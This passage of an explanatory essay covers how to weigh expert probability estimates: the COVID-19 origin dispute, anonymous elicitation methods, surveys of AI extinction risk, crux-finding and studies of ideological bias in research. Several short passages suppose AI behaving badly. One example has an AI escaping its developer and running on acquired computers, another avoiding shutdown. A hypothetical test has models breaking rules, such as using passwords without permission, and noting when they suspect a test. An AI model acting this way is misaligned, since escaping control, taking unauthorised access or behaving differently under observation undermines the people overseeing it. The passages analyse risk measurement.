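None of this shows where the virus came from. If the authors overstated their confidence, outsiders should give their word less weight and rely on the remaining evidence. The overstatement would not be a reason to adopt the opposite conclusion, since the authors' conclusion could still be right.

The evidence for a market origin has grown since 2020, as Garry summarized for the subcommittee. Most of the earliest known patients lived near Wuhan's Huanan market, including people with no connection to it, and there was no similar cluster around the Wuhan institute. Positive samples were concentrated in the corner of the market where traders sold live mammals. The stall with the most positive samples also held genetic traces of raccoon dogs and civets, which can catch this kind of virus. In *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*,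 Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022) argued from early genomes that the virus had probably jumped to people at least twice, which is easier to explain with a market full of animals than with one infected laboratory worker. A later correction sharply reduced the statistical support for two jumps, though the corrected analysis still favored them.

Andersen, Holmes, Rambaut and Garry all co-authored that study, so it is not an independent check on their earlier judgment. But Michael Worobey also co-authored it. He had signed the Science letter calling for both possibilities to be taken seriously, and came to favor the market after analyzing the data. His change of view is easier to trust because he had publicly treated the question as open before he did the analysis. Gounder (2026) notes in *Fact-check* that the live mammals were gone before anyone began taking samples, so the market case lacks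 direct evidence from them. Critics add that doctors may have found more cases near the market because they looked there first.

American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin. In July 2023 the FBI and the Energy Department favored a laboratory incident, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favored natural exposure, and the CIA and one other agency were undecided. In January 2025 the CIA came to favor the laboratory explanation, with low confidence. The four questions apply to that shift too. The agency cited no new intelligence, and it published the change within days of getting a new director, John Ratcliffe, a Trump appointee who had long favored that explanation. Both facts suggest pressure. But the agency had begun its review under his predecessor in the Biden administration, and outsiders cannot tell when the analysts changed their minds without seeing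 the internal drafts. The agency may also have faced earlier pressure in the other direction. According to a CIA memorandum released by Senator Rand Paul's office, Fauci had encouraged the agency to consult Andersen, Holmes and Garry, all of whom had argued that the virus had features consistent with a natural origin.

In June 2025, the WHO's scientific advisory group on the origin of COVID-19 judged that the weight of the available evidence favored a spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not handed over records the group had requested. In 2024 surveys, experts and forecasters also leaned toward a spillover, but gave an accident a substantial minority probability. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the argument resumed in July 2026 with the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries.

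### Using the four questions on AI risk estimates

Suppose a forecaster put the chance of humans losing control of an advanced AI system at 10% in August 2026 and at 3% in October. To justify that drop, the forecaster needs evidence about 3.6 times more likely if humans will keep control than if they will lose it. Another forecaster who went from 10% to 25% needs evidence three times more likely if humans will lose control than if they will keep it. Both should be able to name their evidence. The second might cite the warnings from Anthropic insiders in September, but then has to ask how much less likely those warnings would have been if the danger were small, since a company may have commercial reasons to sound alarmed.

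Dates will help less with AI risk than they did with the virus. Weeks separated the pangolin data from Trump's endorsement of the laboratory theory. But the insiders' warnings, the proposed ban on superintelligence and Trump's dismissal of the danger all came within about two weeks in September 2026, so the timing of a shift that autumn may not show whether the forecaster was responding to the evidence or to the party label. Telling the two apart will depend more on the forecaster's own list of evidence and on estimates dated before September.

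The forecaster also has to keep estimating the same claim. "Any type of laboratory-based scenario" covered three events that the evidence affected differently, and "AI catastrophe" can cover an escape from human control, a terrorist's use of a model and the extinction of humanity. A test result that makes one of these less likely may not change the probability of the others.

| Question | What to collect | Points to evidence | Points to pressure |
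|---|---|---|---|
| Did the evidence change? | A list of new findings, with a likelihood ratio for each and a separate list for each claim | The ratios multiply to roughly the size of the change, after allowing for findings that overlap | A large change with a short list, or evidence that bears on a different claim |
| Did the shift come before the party label? | Dated estimates from before and after September 2026, including some from outside the United States | The shift began earlier, or forecasters of differing politics moved together | The shift began later, and its direction matches the forecaster's politics |
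| Did private and public views differ at the same time? | A confidential estimate from the same week as the public one, and earlier drafts of the wording | The numbers match, and the hedges survive editing | The public number is higher or lower, or the wording hardens with no new finding |
| What motives did people state? | Notes from the time on employers, funders, pending bills and colleagues who would benefit | The reasons concern AI systems and how people use them | The reasons concern who will quote the number |

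## Collecting estimates that experts would not give under their own names

Congressional investigators learned the virologists' private odds only because they could demand the messages, and by then three years had passed. Researchers who study AI risk have no such power, so they need experts to volunteer honest numbers while the numbers are still useful. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts. It can protect them by separating their names from their answers, or by scrambling the answers so that no single one reveals what an expert believes. Another approach, which doesn't rely on secrecy, asks opponents to work out together what would change their minds.

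### Asking specialists anonymously

John Halstead, a philosopher and filmmaker in Oxford, was making a documentary about the origin of COVID-19. According to Medical Brief, a South African news site, he kept hearing conflicting claims about what most experts believed, with no data behind them. He turned to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, which ran a survey. In *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) report that they invited 1,138 specialists, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, from six world regions and received usable answers from 168 people in 47 countries.

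On average, these specialists gave a natural origin 77% and a research-related accident 21%. The median for a natural origin was higher, at 90%, because a minority with much lower numbers pulled the average down. Forty-two people put a natural origin at 96% or more, and 32 put it at 50% or less. "Proximal Origin" was much further from the average for an accident than the odds its authors gave each other in private.

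Experts registered for payment in one system and filled in the survey in another, so even the survey's staff could not tell who had written what. The team invited nobody from countries that Freedom House, a pro-democracy organization, rates as "not free," because governments there might monitor or punish scientists. That rule excluded every scientist in China, including those closest to the first outbreak. To avoid blame, the team asked about types of origin without mentioning any country's or institution's actions. It also compared only broad groups, such as virologists with epidemiologists, because an average for a small group could have undermined anonymity. Only three respondents were virologists from Oceania, for example, and colleagues could have guessed at their views from a published average.

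The 15% response rate limits what we can conclude from these numbers. The spread of the answers implies a sampling margin of only about 4 points on the 77% average, but that margin holds only if the 970 people who gave no usable answer think like the 168 who did. If experts who put the probability of a natural origin at 50% or less were half as willing to reply as the others, they would make up about 32% of those invited, instead of the 19% in the results. If they were twice as willing, they would make up about 11%. The survey is therefore good evidence that a real minority of specialists doubts the natural explanation, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of that minority.

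The survey's technical annex raises a different worry, about how much the respondents had read. The team asked which of eight publications they knew and included one that did not exist, "Hanlen et al. (2022)," to catch careless or untruthful answers. Medical Brief reports that one in three claimed to know it. Only 22% knew of the DEFUSE grant proposal. Writing in *Specialist Opinion*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, cites the annex's finding that 11% knew none of the listed studies, which he calls "telling." Seth Baum, one of the survey's authors, replied that familiarity had no significant correlation with views on the origin. This offers limited reassurance, because a question that leads a third of people to claim they know a fictional paper measures familiarity badly, and a bad measure tends to hide real correlations. The 77% probably reflects what informed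 people in the field had picked up more than it reflects 168 separate reviews of the evidence.

Wain-Hobson also concluded that a silent minority is ready to speak if someone guarantees anonymity. That may be true, but the survey can't show it, because nobody answered under their own name for comparison. To measure how much anonymity changes experts' answers, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to a signed or an anonymous version of the same questions.

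Anonymity also does not remove the interests that members of a profession share. Virologists and epidemiologists did not differ significantly about the origin of COVID-19. But virologists put the chance that a laboratory accident would cause the next pandemic at 8% on average, while epidemiologists put it at 21%. Virologists may know better how safe their laboratories are. Stricter rules would also burden them, and they would have the same reason to dislike those rules whether or not they were named.

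### A panel with less at stake

Halstead also commissioned estimates from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Few of them had careers in virology to protect. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that 54 superforecasters, after ten weeks of online discussion, collectively gave a 74% chance to a natural origin, 25% to a research accident and 1% to anything else. If fear of colleagues had still been distorting the specialists' anonymous answers, the two groups would probably have differed more. But the superforecasters relied on papers that virologists had written, including "Proximal Origin", so any distortion in the literature could have affected both groups.

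The superforecasters' estimates also formed two clusters, a split not visible in the average. Ten of the 54 thought an accident was the most likely origin. The group mostly agreed about how often viruses jump from animals to people, but disagreed about whether Chinese officials had behaved like people hiding an accident or like any authoritarian government in a crisis.

The client's involvement visibly affected the panel's estimates. On December 21, 2023, Halstead sent the panel questions and a reading list covering both sides. Over the next few days, the panel's estimate for a natural origin fell from 73% to 67%, though it later recovered. Even a balanced list can move a panel, because members can infer from it what the client thinks they have missed. Anyone running a panel on AI risk should record a full set of estimates before the sponsor comments.

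### List experiments

A promise of anonymity works only if experts believe it, and an employee of an AI company might suspect that the employer could trace a web survey. A list experiment protects people even if someone later obtains every answer sheet. It has four steps:

1. The researcher writes four harmless statements, such as "I have worked in more than one country" and "I reviewed papers for a conference this year."
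2. The researcher divides the experts at random into two groups. One group sees the four statements. The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think AI is more likely than not to cause a global catastrophe by 2050."
3. All the experts report how many of the statements are true of them, without indicating which.
4. The researcher subtracts the first group's average count from the second group's.

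Suppose the experts shown four statements agree with 2.1 on average, and those shown five agree with 2.4. Because the experts were assigned at random, the two groups should agree equally often with the four statements they share. The extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 30% of the experts hold that view. The same method works in an organization devoted to AI safety, where the sensitive statement might be the opposite one, that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%.

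This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin on the difference is 1.96 × √(1/n + 1/n), where n is the number of people per group. With 500 per group, the margin is about 12 percentage points, so if the estimate is 30%, the true share probably lies between 18% and 42%. Splitting the 168 respondents of the origin survey would give 84 per group and a margin of about 30 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A direct anonymous question to all 168 would have a margin of only about 7 points. Small expert panels therefore can't rely on list experiments.

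The method also fails to hide the sensitive view when all four harmless statements are true of someone who holds it, because that person has to answer "five." Researchers avoid this by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. People may also lower their count to distance themselves from a statement they find embarrassing. Even a perfect list experiment gives only the share of experts who agree with a statement, while someone assessing AI risk usually wants each expert's probability.

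### Randomized response

Stanley Warner proposed a more efficient way to scramble answers in 1965. In a common version of his method, each expert privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. They must answer "yes" if they roll a 1, "no" if they roll a 6, and truthfully otherwise. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" was forced, but the researcher knows how many forced answers to expect. If 30% of the experts hold the sensitive view, the share answering "yes" should be 1/6 + (4/6 × 30%), or about 36.7%. The researcher runs this calculation backward to get from 36.7% to 30%.

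With 168 people the margin is about 11 points, far better than the list experiment's 30, but matching the precision of a direct question would still take about two and a half times as many people. The protection is also partial. A person who holds the view answers "yes" five times in six, and a person who doesn't answers "yes" one time in six, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 5. An employer who thought there was a 30% chance that an employee held the view would raise that estimate to 68% after seeing the employee's "yes." Making more rolls force an answer protects people better but widens the margin. Also, some people who roll a 1 will refuse to answer "yes" to something they consider false and damaging.

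For a few dozen experts, the practical choice is an outside organization they trust to keep names separate from answers. Scrambling makes more sense with thousands of respondents. A list experiment with 2,778 people, the number who answered the best-known survey of AI researchers, would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

### What AI researchers have answered

That survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. They wrote to about 20,000 people in October 2023, and about 15% took part. The survey is old for such a fast-moving field, but Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used it as the benchmark for human opinion in November 2026.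 In one question, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The 1,321 researchers who received this wording gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, so no single figure represents the field.

Small changes in wording changed the estimates. Another random group was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. Both medians can't be right for the whole field, because one route to extinction can't be more probable than all routes combined. Naming a vivid cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents,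 depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

An open-ended question gives a very different impression. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can put extinction at 5% and worry more about how companies are using AI today. But a politician can quote the average of 16.2% to alarm people or the 3% to reassure them, and will be citing AI researchers accurately either way.

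The critics' main objection concerns who chose to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other skeptics also declined, the published numbers would be too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, raises a different possibility, that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That optimism could raise or lower their risk estimates.

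Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. That is good evidence against the idea that activists flooded the survey, but it doesn't address people like Dietterich, who appear in no subgroup. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of those who didn't reply had stayed away because of their opinions. If all of those roughly 1,700 people would have answered zero, and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the median for the whole 20,000 would move to what is now the 45th percentile of the answers, which Grace says is still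 5%. The median is therefore fairly robust to this kind of refusal, though this doesn't show that it is an accurate forecast.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. The study took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. These figures are well above a median of 5% for extinction, but they describe a much milder outcome. "Catastrophe" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues warn that small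 changes in these definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. Many panelists are named as co-authors of the paper, so their colleagues know that they took part, though not what they answered.

Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result measures a policy preference and cannot be used as a probability estimate.

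Some experts already give high numbers under their own names. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures have different deadlines and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also come only from people who were willing to be quoted. In a discussion of a 2021 survey of people working on AI risk, one commenter guessed that attaching names favors lower estimates (*Existential risk from AI survey results*). By 2026 the opposite could be true in some workplaces. Finding out would require assigning experts at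 random to sign their estimates or stay anonymous, which the COVID-19 survey did not do.

### Getting opponents to name their cruxes

Anonymous surveys show that experts disagree about AI risk but give little idea why. Adversarial collaboration is one way to find out. People who disagree work together under rules and tests they settle in advance, and they look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger issue.

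The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute first tried something similar on a large scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then joined teams and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was about 3%. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

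Its problems with recruitment and dropout are still instructive. Williams, who wrote up the biological risk results with the institute, explains that the institute had recruited some experts through organizations working on existential risk. Those experts were probably more worried than typical specialists. Fourteen experts on biological risk completed the first survey, but only seven completed the last one. Those seven gave extinction from pathogens about a 1% chance, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so their records don't show which group to believe about 2100.

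In 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project, which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues described the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in the subject, and 11 who were not, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the two groups read the same material, argued and revised their estimates. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the unworried group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

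The best short-term crux they found was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups by only about one point. The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the unworried group gave AI a 30% chance of doing severe harm to humanity, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave it 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon very powerful AI would arrive and whether people would have time to adapt.

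Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar diagnosis from public material. They used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly differed over forecasts and causes, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to settle the matter with evidence. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. However, a podcast contains only what guests are willing to say in public, which Koçak and colleagues note may not match their private reasoning.

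Conditional probabilities show whether a proposed crux is a real one. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and Ben puts it at 1%. They consider whether, before 2030, an AI system will escape its developer and run for a month on computers it has acquired.

| | Chance of an escape | Catastrophe, if it escapes | Catastrophe, if it doesn't | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
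| Ana | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

Each overall estimate has to equal the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of an escape. For Ben that is (0.1 × 5.5%) + (0.9 × 0.5%) = 1%. If the numbers didn't add up, he would have to change one of them before continuing. This question is a crux for both Ana and Ben because either answer would noticeably change their estimates. If Ana had written 21% and 19% instead of 30% and 10%, it wouldn't be a crux for her, even if she often brought it up in debates.

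The gap between Ana's and Ben's estimates is now 19 points. If no AI escapes, it will shrink to 9.5 points. If one does, it will grow to 24.5 points, even though Ben's estimate will have risen more than fivefold. The ratio between the estimates, however, will shrink only if an AI escapes. Ana's estimate is 20 times Ben's today and would still be 20 times his without an escape, but only about five and a half times his after one. Two people running such a project should therefore agree in advance on what counts as getting closer.

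Writing down the conditional estimates also makes it harder for experts to ignore evidence under political pressure. If an AI system escapes in 2028 and Ben still gives 1%, anyone can ask why he isn't giving the 5.5% he wrote down for that case. He may have a good answer, such as other evidence that has come in since, but he can't pretend that the escape was never relevant. Ana faces the same question if no system has escaped by 2030 and she still gives 20%.

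### When the panel shares one outlook

None of these methods can correct for the choice of panel. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same extinction question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The poll was anonymous, but the audience had come to hear Nate Soares talk about his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Still, most of the gap between the initial 50% and the AI researchers' 5% must reflect who was in the room. A panel drawn from the accelerationist investors around Trump would presumably err toward low estimates, even if its members answered just as honestly.

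| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Unworried group in the institute's 2023 project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Worried group in the institute's 2023 project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
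| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date, companies unimpeded | 50% |

Adding people with the same outlook barely improves the average. If each expert's error has a correlation of r with every other expert's, then n experts are as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 100 is equivalent to about two independent experts. The panel's close agreement will make the average look precise, but that agreement mostly reflects their shared outlook.

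Language models are an extreme case because they have no careers to lose. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 of them the extinction question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so their agreement adds almost nothing to what people had already published.

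Anonymity can also create a new kind of shading. Respondents who know that a newspaper will report the average can answer 90% or zero to influence it, and nobody will ask them to explain. In a panel of 20, one person who answers 90% instead of an honest 10% raises the average by 4 percentage points. Asking for written reasons and reporting the median alongside the average both make this harder.

The best protection against a one-sided panel is to choose its members by a rule published in advance, such as inviting every author at certain conferences, and to report results separately for people with different starting views. A panel on AI risk should also ask its members about their politics and employers, because it is trying to detect pressure from those sources. Reporting results by group can conflict with the promise of anonymity. If only three members of a panel are Republicans, publishing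 their average would let colleagues guess what each of them said. The organizers would have to recruit more Republicans or leave that comparison out.

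## Testing whether analysts' politics reach their results

Even an honest and politically balanced panel will misjudge AI risk if the studies it relies on are all biased in the same direction. Social scientists have tested whether their colleagues trust a claim because of who made it, choose the analysis that gives the answer they want, or judge papers less critically when they like the conclusions.

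### The same statement under different names

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, most of them by prominent mainstream economists. Everyone read the same statements, randomly attributed to a mainstream source, a less mainstream one, or no one. One statement, for example, appeared under the name of either the economist Richard Thaler or the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer.

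Economists' agreement with statements attributed to mainstream names averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.26 points (7.3%) lower when the names were less mainstream and 0.41 points (11.3%) lower when no name was given. Yet 82% of the same economists told Javdani and Chang that people should judge an argument only by its content.

Economists agreed least with statements that had no name attached, so even a less mainstream name seems to have helped. This suggests that economists defer to prominent people in general. However, the group that saw no names had also read a notice that the researchers had withheld the sources so that economists would judge the content alone. That notice may have made them more critical.

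An economist who can't check a statement may reasonably rely on its author's record, so trusting a name isn't always a bias. Javdani and Chang argued that if this were the whole explanation, economists of all political views should have reacted about equally. Instead, replacing a mainstream name lowered agreement by about 5% of a standard deviation among economists on the far left and by 36% among those on the far right. But economists with different politics may also sincerely disagree about which scholars are reliable, which is the problem Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised about Kahan's experiment. The content of the statements also divided economists more than the names did. Even when all the names were mainstream, economists on the far right agreed with the statements less than those on the far left, by 61% of a standard deviation, and hiding the names would not have removed that disagreement.

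The labels were schools of economics, not political parties, which limits what the experiment can show about partisanship. Partisan gaps in economic forecasts are more direct evidence about parties. Most of the less mainstream sources stood to the left of the mainstream ones, so the experiment could detect right-leaning economists marking down a source on their left but had no equivalent test for left-leaning economists. The small reaction on the far left therefore does not show that those economists are less biased. Some pairs also crossed disciplines, such as Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud, and an economist might distrust Freud on economics for reasons unrelated to politics. Only about 15% of the economists invited took part.

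*Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025), a follow-up with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries, found that PhD students reacted to less mainstream names more than twice as strongly as undergraduates and master's students did. Either training strengthens this reaction, or students who already share the mainstream outlook are more likely to stay. The same question arises about any specialized field, including AI safety, whose members may have entered it because they already thought the danger was large.

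### Identical data, 71 teams

Producing a research result takes many more decisions than agreeing with a statement in a survey. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examines whether politics affects those decisions by returning to an experiment that Breznau had organized with two other colleagues. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programs.

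Before analyzing any data, the researchers said whether they thought their country should relax or toughen its immigration laws. All the teams then received the same international survey data. They reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as they thought best. Together they submitted 1,253 statistical models, each estimating how much support for welfare programs changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates went from a fall of 7 points at the 10th percentile to a rise of 5 points at the 90th.

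Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. The average estimate was 0.014 (a rise of 1.4 points) for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The raw gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was only 0.033. Adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skills, experience and size widened it to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. Most of the increase came from the adjustment for discipline.

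Adjusting for discipline can legitimately widen a gap in estimates. If anti-immigration researchers happened to work in disciplines whose usual methods give high estimates, their tendency toward low estimates would show up only when they were compared with colleagues in the same discipline. But the result depends on how the analyst defines the disciplines, and the later dispute centered on those definitions.

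Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to combinations of five design choices:

- whether to merge attitudes toward several programs, such as health care and housing, into one score;
- whether to measure the number of immigrants already in a country or the yearly flow;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include every available country;
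- whether to include the 2016 survey.

To estimate how much these choices mattered, they scored each combination by the average result of all the models that used it. Differences in these scores accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap. That figure is partly circular, because only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest scores, so those scores are averages of these teams' own results. The calculation shows that the teams made different choices, but not that other teams would have got the same results from those choices.

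Other participants had rated each design without seeing its results. They gave moderate teams the best average score and pro-immigration teams the worst. Strong views may lead to worse designs or, as Borjas and Breznau acknowledge, reviewers may prefer conventional ones.

### The reanalysis and the reply

Brodeur (2026) calls a result reproducible if the original data and methods yield it again, and robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data also support it. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but concluded that they were not robust. They reported a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Once they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

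A Substack post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains how a team can drop out in this way. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams within the same disciplinary category, so a team that is alone in its category contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. According to the post, Auspurg and Brüderl also ran 84 versions of the analysis, and 81 showed no significant effect. The other three were the original analysis and two close variants.

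Borjas and Breznau rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), calling the claim of a coding error "simply false" and concluding that their findings needed no correction. In another version of the reply, they cited as a sign of bias that their critics had rechecked more than ten studies and found none of them robust. But researchers who mostly recheck papers they already doubt would have a similar record, and that record does not settle whether four teams dropped out of this analysis.

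In the original paper's *Supplementary Materials*, Borjas and Breznau also classified teams only by the lead researcher's discipline. The gap was 0.068 and still significant, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one unusual set of categories. They got a gap of 0.080 with a category for every combination of disciplines, but this is a weak answer to the criticism, because dividing 71 teams among 28 combinations is likely to leave even more teams alone in their category. Auspurg and Brüderl also objected to how the paper measured and weighted the results. They found no significant effect either when they used the measure and weights from an earlier paper that Breznau had co-written on the same data.

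The two sides also disagree about which set of checks is fair. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a 10% significance threshold, which is looser than the usual 5%. Their critics ran 84 and found a significant effect in almost none of them. Each side considered its own versions reasonable. Running many analyses therefore can't settle a dispute like this unless the opponents first agree on which ones to run.

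Nobody disputes that results varied widely among the 71 teams, but it is now only a possibility that ideology explains part of that variation. With no adjustments and equal weight for each team, the gap was 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, so the true value could plausibly lie between −0.01 and 0.11. That range includes both zero and the original paper's 0.085. Nine anti-immigration teams were too few to settle the matter. With 31 teams on each side and a similar spread, the margin of error would have been about a third smaller. The experiment also assigned everyone the same question, so it could not detect whether researchers avoid politically sensitive topics.

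Commentators were less cautious. Education Next's *Do Campus Monocultures Create Groupthink?* presented the original paper as evidence that bias on campus extends to quantitative research. After the reanalysis, Smith (2026), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, called Borjas "the right's favorite immigration economist" and treated the result as refuted. The people most eager to cite a finding about political bias, or its refutation, may have political reasons for doing so.

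It isn't clear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. A commenter on the Substack post pointed out that libertarians often favor immigration because it might reduce support for welfare programs, while many left-leaning academics hope for the opposite. If both groups skewed their results toward what they hoped to find, their errors could partly cancel out, and the experiment would show little bias.

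### Reviewers and unwelcome conclusions

Peer review is easier to test because an experimenter can change a paper's conclusion and leave everything else alone. In 1975, Abramowitz and two colleagues sent psychologists of differing politics a short report comparing student activists, who had occupied a campus building, with other students. The two versions described identical methods, but the activists had better psychological well-being in one and worse in the other. Left-leaning psychologists judged the paper more publishable when the activists had better well-being. Reviewers' politics made little difference, however, to their ratings of specific aspects of scientific quality. Personal preference seems to affect overall verdicts more than answers to narrow questions about, say, sample size.

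Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022), in *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, ran a similar test in Norway with invented research on relations between the majority population and minorities. One version supported the theory that contact between groups improves relations, which leans left-liberal, and the other supported a theory that emphasizes conflict. Researchers who read the contact version rated the study's design better and more relevant, although both versions had the same design. On a topic without political associations, reversing the conclusion made no such difference.

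That comparison is the best reason to suspect politics here, because reviewers can also dislike a conclusion for scientific reasons. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney had 75 journal reviewers judge papers with identical procedures but different results, and they were harsher on results that contradicted their theoretical views, which weren't partisan. The Norwegian researchers may likewise have believed that contact theory has better support, and so looked harder for flaws when a study went against it. Even if reviewers do this for non-partisan reasons, journals will still publish too many papers that agree with the prevailing view.

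In AI research, reviewers who expect catastrophe might find faults in a reassuring evaluation that they would overlook in an alarming one, and reviewers who think the danger is exaggerated might do the reverse. A journal or conference could reduce both errors by having reviewers score the question and methods before they see the results. Abramowitz's findings also suggest having reviewers score specific criteria before they give an overall verdict.

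### One set of AI tests, four headlines

Researchers who evaluate AI systems face the same kinds of choices as the immigration teams. Suppose a company compares an old and a new AI model on 200 office tasks. Each task gives the model a chance to break a rule, for example by using a password without permission. Both models attempt each task five times, which makes 1,000 runs per model.

The old model tries to break a rule in 60 runs, all on the same 15 tasks, and succeeds in 10 of those runs. The new model tries in 40 runs, each on a different task, and succeeds in 20. The old model's output mentions that it may be in a test in 100 runs, and the new model's output does in 500. Neither model tries to break a rule in any of those runs.

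| How the company counts misbehavior | Old model | New model | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, as a share of all runs | 6.0% | 4.0% | Misbehavior falls by a third |
| Attempts, leaving out runs where the model suspected a test | 6.7% | 8.0% | Misbehavior rises by a fifth |
| Tasks with at least one attempt | 7.5% | 20.0% | Misbehavior nearly triples |
| Successful attempts, as a share of all runs | 1.0% | 2.0% | Misbehavior doubles |

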